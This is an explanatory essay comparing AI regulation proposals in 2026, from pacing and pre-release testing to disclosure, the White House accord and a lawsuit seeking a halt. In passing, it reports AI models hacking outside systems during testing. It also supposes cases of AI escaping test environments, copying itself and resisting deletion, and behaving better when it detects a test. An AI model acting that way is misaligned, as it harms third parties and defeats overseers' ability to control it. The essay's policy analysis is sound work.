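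In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the most advanced development more generally. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

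Pacing makes sense only if giving safety researchers more time reduces the danger. If AI's help doubled the speed of progress, two years of advances would arrive in one, and a speed limit that restored the old pace would give researchers an extra year. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from them how things go wrong. MIRI expects researchers to need far more time. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible would expect the limit only to delay any benefits to medicine and the economy by a year.

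The effect of a slowdown also depends on who slows down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's earlier plan put an international agreement first. A domestic limit is safest while the country's companies are well ahead. If American companies led by nine months and a limit delayed them by six, they would still be ahead. If it delayed them by a year, a foreign company that ignored the limit would overtake them, and the limit would then reduce the danger only if that company was at least as careful as the American ones.

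Critics object to letting a company's chief executive set the terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently ahead and preparing to sell shares. When Amodei called in June for mandatory tests, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. A speed limit would benefit whoever was ahead when it began. That is a good reason for a legislature to write the limit and a public body to enforce it, but the limit could still be useful.

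### Testing before release

The US government already examines some AI models before public release. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

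On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. If a company expects the government to block unapproved models, it has to seek approval regardless of the order's wording.

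The government has kept its framework for evaluating AI models secret. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials hold back a model because it is dangerous or because they dislike its maker. There is some basis for this concern, because the government had already barred Anthropic from federal contracts after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses.

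A person can support testing AI models before release without believing in an AI takeover. They need only think that some models could help people attack computer systems or make weapons, and that tests can reveal this. If those fears are exaggerated, the public loses about a month's use of each new model, and the government keeps a power it can abuse.

Such testing leaves a serious gap in protection against a takeover, because a model can be dangerous before its release. The models that attacked Hugging Face and other real targets in 2026 did so while companies were testing them. The government might never examine an AI that improved its own successors inside a company. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help because they would also see how the company trains and uses its models internally.

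### Disclosure and outside checks

Lighter measures let companies build what they like but make them reveal more about it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

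On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
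2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements and carries no penalty for a company that ignores it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. That suggests the first two layers are not enough when managers want to press ahead. The outside auditor could do more, but only if it had the power to publish its findings or take them to a regulator.

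Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the accord as a finished solution, while Amodei called it "a start". According to the text, laws might eventually follow. If they do, lawmakers could turn the four layers into legal duties without designing a new system.

Britain wants countries to agree on similar principles. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced on 30 November 2026 that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Business Quarter reported in December that he would put international principles ahead of a dedicated British law, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

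A government could sign a principle that humans must keep control of AI, and claim to follow it while its companies ignored it. Shared reports of incidents would be more useful. If an AI in one country escaped from its test environment, developers elsewhere could look for the same fault in their own systems. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents to each other, which Amodei welcomes.

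Reporting and audits would be useful even if no AI ever sought power. If the fear is wrong, companies lose some staff time and secrecy. The greater danger is that governments will treat disclosure as sufficient. Incident reports help people prevent later failures, so they would not help if the first failure were a takeover.

### Vance's case for existing law

Vice President JD Vance would rather start with existing US laws. In September 2026 he dismissed the idea that AI would seize nuclear weapons and send out killer robots, as in the *Terminator* films, saying "That's actually not gonna happen." IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports that he took the danger of AI-assisted hacking seriously. He thought the best answer was better cyber defence, and that competition and product liability could address much of the remaining risk. If they failed, the government could add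 to them.

Vance is also suspicious of companies that ask the government to regulate them, and compared their requests to a Trojan horse. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) adds that he did not explain what he thought they hoped to gain. He wants the United States to stay ahead of China, and warns that a "massive new regulatory regime" could make the problem worse, though he accepts that careful and deliberate rules can make people safer. Trump went further, dismissing recent concerns about AI as a "hoax", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* (2026). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as Sunil (2026) reports in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*.

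Trying familiar laws first, as Vance prefers, makes sense for harms that people can recover from. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, its victims can sue, and the cost of lawsuits gives every company a reason to prevent similar harm. But Vance gave no argument that a takeover is impossible. The idea's resemblance to a film is not evidence for or against it, and most people who fear a takeover do not expect it to look like *Terminator*.

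Product liability also works badly for very large disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the most the company can expect to pay is 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, so it has only a fifth of the financial incentive it should have to prevent the disaster. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Aguirre's strict liability has the same limit, which is one reason he combines it with caps on compute.

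### A lawsuit that seeks a halt

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under existing law. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, a far stricter goal than Vance's. The complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings about human extinction. Swenson reports that the plaintiffs object to treating the development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

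The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges five such practices, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. The plaintiffs argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. They also say they had to divert resources from other work, which matters because a private plaintiff can sue under this law only after losing money or property. No court had ruled on these claims when the suit was filed.

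The nonprofits suing to stop the development of advanced AI do not need to prove that a takeover is likely. The full title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are easier to document. But a judge who agreed that the companies had broken the law could order them to fix particular practices rather than stop all development.

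A complete victory in the lawsuit would stop only five American companies. Anyone who thinks this would make people safer has to assume more than MIRI does, because an international halt would restrain every country, while this one would leave foreign developers free to catch up. The lawsuit could still help if it forced the companies to disclose internal documents or pushed Congress to act.

### Which beliefs each policy needs

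For this comparison, a sceptic is someone who thinks an AI takeover is too unlikely to matter but accepts that AI can cause ordinary harm.

| Policy | What must be true about a takeover | What else must be true | Why a sceptic might accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | The risk is at least several percent, and milder measures would leave most of it | Countries can detect and stop cheating for as long as the halt lasts | No good reason |
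| Limits on compute and autonomy | The danger comes from AI that is autonomous, general and superhuman | Tools provide most of the benefits, and compute remains a good guide to ability | The liability rules would also cover ordinary accidents |
| Pacing | The risk falls if safety researchers have more time | Rivals slow down too, or are far enough behind | More time to prepare for cyberattacks and job losses |
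| Testing before release | Nothing | Tests reveal dangerous abilities, and officials apply the rules fairly | Protection against hacking and weapons |
| Incident reports and outside audits | Nothing | Auditors are independent and can see what matters | Protection against fraud, accidents and security flaws |
| Existing liability and competition law only | The risk is negligible, or people could recover from a failed attempt | Companies can pay for the harm they cause | It avoids the cost of new rules |

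People who disagree about the risk of an AI takeover could still all accept incident reports, outside audits, and pre-release testing under published rules. Someone who expects a takeover would consider these far too weak by themselves, but could support them because they might produce evidence for stronger measures.

The two sides could also agree in advance on what evidence would justify stopping. For example, a law might require a company to suspend training if auditors found that a model had copied itself to outside computers and resisted deletion. A sceptic who is confident this will never happen would expect to lose little by agreeing. Someone who fears a takeover would gain a commitment that might be impossible to get later, when a company had billions of dollars at stake. The rule would be useful only if the warning came before the AI was too powerful to stop, and if the model did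 not behave better whenever it detected signs of a test.
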